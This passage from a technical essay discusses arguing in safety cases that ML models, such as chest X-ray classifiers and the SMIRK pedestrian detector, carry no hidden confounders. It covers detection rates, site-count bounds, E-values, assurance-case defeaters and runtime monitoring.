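If a search that detects 80% of confounders finds none, the probability that one remains falls from p = 50% to 17%. If the search detects 36%, the share of planted weak subgroups that Domino found, the probability falls only to 39%. A search that can't detect the relevant kind of cue leaves it at 50%, however many hours the developers spend on it.

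A second search helps only if it can find confounders that the first missed. Two independent methods that each find 80% of confounders would together lower the probability that one remains from 50% to about 4%. If both miss the same 20%, the probability falls only to about 17%, the same as with one method. Saliency maps and slice discovery could easily both miss differences in contrast, because both usually rely on a person to recognise what the images have in common.

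### Building the strongest argument

Developers can more usefully argue that no unrecorded confounder remains that would make the network fail dangerously in its stated use. The claim that none remains at all is too broad, because almost any dataset contains harmless ones. No published case appears to make the full argument for the narrower claim, but developers could build one from existing methods.

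Developers would begin with a causal account of how the data were acquired, covering who selected each patient, which machine took the image, what treatment the patient had already received and how the label was assigned. They would use it to identify every route by which something other than the disease could influence both image and label. Designing the data collection to block those routes is better still. If staff assign ill and healthy patients to scanners at random, for example, the choice of scanner can correlate with illness only by chance. Scripts generated all of SMIRK's images, so its acquisition records are about as complete as they could be. Hospital records are much less complete, and the people who write the account may not know about practices on other wards.

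The next step is to search for confounders the account missed and to measure how often the search succeeds. Developers can plant artefacts of many kinds and strengths in copies of the data, ask a separate team to find them, and use the success rate as an estimate of s. This estimate covers only the kinds of artefact that somebody thought to plant. If the search finds 90% of planted artefacts but only half of the plausible confounders are of those kinds, s could be as low as 45%.

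Developers then need test data that someone else has collected in a different way, because another random sample from the same archive would have the same correlations. For skin lesions, this could mean photographing every mole before a doctor examines it, so that the doctor's suspicion can't determine which moles are marked with ink. For chest X-rays, it could mean using images of all patients who arrive at an emergency department over several months, taken before any of them receives a drain. Developers can use the acquisition account to choose test sites where it predicts that a suspicious correlation will disappear or reverse.

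Developers can also use negative controls, which are inputs that should contain no information about the label. Examples are the blank border of an X-ray, or scenes from SMIRK's simulator with the pedestrian deleted. Developers train a new network to predict the original label from these inputs. If it does better than chance, the data contain an unintended cue.

A negative control needs enough examples to be informative. With 200 ill and 200 healthy patients, an AUC of 0.50 has a margin of error of about 0.06, so the test can't rule out a weak cue. The control must also exclude legitimate evidence, such as an enlarged heart or sun-damaged skin. A clean result for the image border doesn't rule out a confounder in the contrast or noise within the lungs.

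Finally, developers can estimate how much harm a confounder would do if the earlier checks had missed it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a hospital has 200 patients a year with a collapsed lung, and a hidden cue that the network relies on stops predicting the condition there, lowering the network's sensitivity from 90% to 50%. The network would miss 80 more patients a year. Those patients would wait longer for a diagnosis if radiologists still read every image and the network only changed the order, but they would go home untreated if nobody read the images that the network cleared.

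This last step can be done without identifying the confounder, but its result depends on the assumed loss of sensitivity. Drenkow's planted watermarks offer one rough way to estimate that loss.

### Thirty thousand images from three hospitals

The number of independent sources limits how much a test can prove. Suppose a network makes no mistakes on n independent images. The 95% upper bound on its error rate is the highest rate that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time:

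bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30,000 images, this bound is 0.01%. But a confounder such as a habit of using markers affects a whole hospital at once. If the 30,000 images come from three hospitals and the network works at all three, n is 3, and the bound on the share of hospitals where it would fail is 63%.

| Sites tested, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the share of sites that would fail |
|---|---|
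| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The images from three hospitals show a great deal about how the network performs at those hospitals but little about how it would perform at a fourth. By the same formula, SMIRK's 208,884 verification images count as one source for any cue that depends on the simulator, because they all come from a single simulator.

Some errors fall between these extremes, because images from one hospital are partly alike. Survey statisticians often approximate the effective sample size as n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ], where n is the total number of images, m is the number per site, and ρ measures how strongly errors cluster within sites. With 10,000 images from each of three hospitals and a ρ of 0.1, the effective sample size of the 30,000 images is about 30.

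The bound also assumes that the tested hospitals are a random sample of those that will use the network. Hospitals that volunteer for research may have newer scanners and more consistent procedures than the rest. Few developers could test at 299 sites, so most would need to support the statistics with causal reasoning. A test at one hospital where the markers follow the reverse pattern can reveal more about the network's reliance on them than tests at ten hospitals with the usual pattern.

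### How strong would the confounder have to be?

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they can't record everything that might explain an association. In *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (2017), Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed the E-value, which measures how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain an association completely. If a disease is RR times as common among exposed people as among unexposed people, with RR above 1, the formula is:

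E = RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)]

In the earlier example with two hospitals, 28% of patients with a marker were ill, compared with 12% of those without. The risk ratio is 2.33, so E is 4.1. A confounder that is 4.1 times as common among patients with a marker, and that makes illness 4.1 times as likely, could explain the whole association. If one of these links is weaker, the confounder could still explain the association if the other is strong enough. Hospital A supplied 90% of the images with markers and 10% of those without, a ratio of 9, and illness was three times as common there. Together, these ratios can produce a risk ratio of up to 9 × 3 / (9 + 3 − 1) = 2.45, enough to explain the observed 2.33.

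No established version of the E-value appears to exist for shortcuts in predictive models. A developer could treat the model's positive prediction as the exposure and ask whether a confounder could explain its association with illness. For a model with 90% sensitivity and specificity on balanced data, illness is nine times as common after a positive prediction as after a negative one. This gives an E-value of 17.5, which seems reassuring.

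In a dataset with equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, where 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy have a marker, the rule "marker means ill" has exactly the same E-value as the model. A high E-value is reassuring in epidemiology because few natural causes have such strong effects, but people who assemble a dataset can accidentally create much stronger links. Pneumonia was 28 times as common in the Mount Sinai images as in the NIH images, and in the first COVID-19 dataset the ratio was infinite because one source had no COVID-19 cases. A high E-value is therefore weak evidence against an unrecorded confounder unless an account of how the data were acquired puts a limit on how strongly source and label can be linked.

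The E-value also measures how strong a confounder would have to be to explain an association completely, but a model can be dangerous even when a confounder explains only part of its performance. A version for predictive models would need to estimate how much performance a model could lose at a new site and how strong the hidden cue would have to be to cause that loss.

### Defeaters and residual doubt

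A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of a safety case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a conclusion is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. Finding a hospital where the pneumonia network fails would rebut the claim that the network works everywhere. Finding that all three test hospitals use the same markers would undercut that claim without showing it to be false.

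*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes a systematic search for defeaters part of building the case. Applied to the argument above, the search could produce a list like this:

| Defeater: the claim holds unless ... | Possible answer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| the source of an image predicts its label | Count labels by source, scanner and department | Sources that nobody recorded |
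| the search can't detect this kind of cue | Score it on planted artefacts | Kinds of cue that nobody planted |
| the test sites share the misleading habit | Choose sites with different habits, or randomise the habit | Habits that are the same everywhere and that nobody suspects |
| the cue is inside the lungs or the lesion | Scan patients from both groups on the same equipment | Traces of treatment within the organ |
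| hospitals change how they work after approval | Monitor results and set conditions for a new review | Harm before anyone notices the change |

The third defeater is the hardest to answer, because recorded data can't reveal a habit that every hospital shares, and developers can randomise only the habits they already suspect.

The number of resolved defeaters is a poor measure of confidence. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation that gives the number of resolved defeaters and the total, such as 9|10, and notes that the notation doesn't define how much confidence each one adds. A confounder that nobody has thought of is missing from both numbers. A team that lists five defeaters and resolves them all scores 5|5, while a more careful team that lists 20 and resolves 18 scores 18|20.

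Language models can help lengthen the list. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, on claims from the safety cases for a particle accelerator's protection system and a drone battery. The model fully identified more than half of the defeaters that human analysts had written, and missed fewer than 15%. The ones it missed tended to challenge an unstated assumption, and "our records include everything that matters" is one such assumption.

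*Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) examines the quality of 171 generated defeaters from two industrial cases, and breaks each one down into what the flaw is, where it is and why it matters. One defeater does challenge an assumption, on the grounds that an adaptive cruise control relies on a machine-learning system whose internal workings nobody has analysed. This doubt is fair, but too general to help an engineer find a particular confounder.

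*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a procedure in which reviewers mark part of an argument as unsupported if an exploratory defeater against it is sustained. Under Assurance 2.0, developers can complete a case with unresolved defeaters only if someone accepts them as residual doubts. These doubts can concern the logic, the evidence or the system's operating environment, and an unrecorded confounder can raise all three kinds. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for documenting each defeater, including the reasons for dismissing it, the remaining risk and the events that should prompt another look. For a suspected scanner effect, one such event could be a hospital buying a new scanner.

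### Should developers make the claim at all?

One objection is that nobody can prove a claim about unrecorded factors, so making it invites false confidence. Approval bodies could instead restrict where and how people use the system, and monitor what happens. Lee and colleagues lend this view some support. They argue that traditional safety cases depend on known failure modes and stable designs, whereas developers discover much of an AI system's behaviour only after training, so its safety case needs continual updating.

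Monitoring can detect a failure even when nobody knows its cause. The hospital in the example with 200 collapsed lungs a year sees about 17 a month. Suppose it investigates whenever the network misses five or more in a month. At the expected sensitivity of 90%, this would happen by chance in about 2% of months. If a hidden cue had lowered sensitivity to 50%, the hospital would have a 98% chance of noticing within the first month. By then the network would have missed about seven more cases than expected, compared with 80 more over a full year.

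Monitoring works only if the hospital learns the true diagnosis of patients whom the network has cleared. If nobody reads their X-rays, the hospital may never count the misses. Monitoring is also too slow for rare and severe failures, since an emergency-braking system might meet very few pedestrians in unusual places before it fails to brake for one.

Limits on use have a similar weakness, because people can define them only by conditions they know about. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a monitor for a self-parking car that combines measurements of conditions such as light, fog, rain and speed to estimate whether the object detector is working safely. Engineers choose these conditions through a hazard analysis, so the monitor could report high confidence while the detector relied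 on a cue the analysis had missed.

The claim that no unrecorded confounder remains is still worth making, mainly because developers rely on it whether or not they write it down. Anyone who expects a test result to hold at a new hospital is assuming that no hidden confounder will invalidate it. Writing the assumption down gives a radiologist or an engineer something specific to dispute, and defending it can uncover problems that monitoring would reveal only after patients had been harmed.

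The two approaches work best together, when they support a narrower claim. A developer could state which kinds of confounder the search would have found and how often, how many independent sites the network has worked at, and how much harm a missed confounder could do before monitoring caught it. An approval body can check each statement and limit the network's use accordingly. With three clean test sites and a bound of 63%, it would have good reason to require a radiologist to still read every image.
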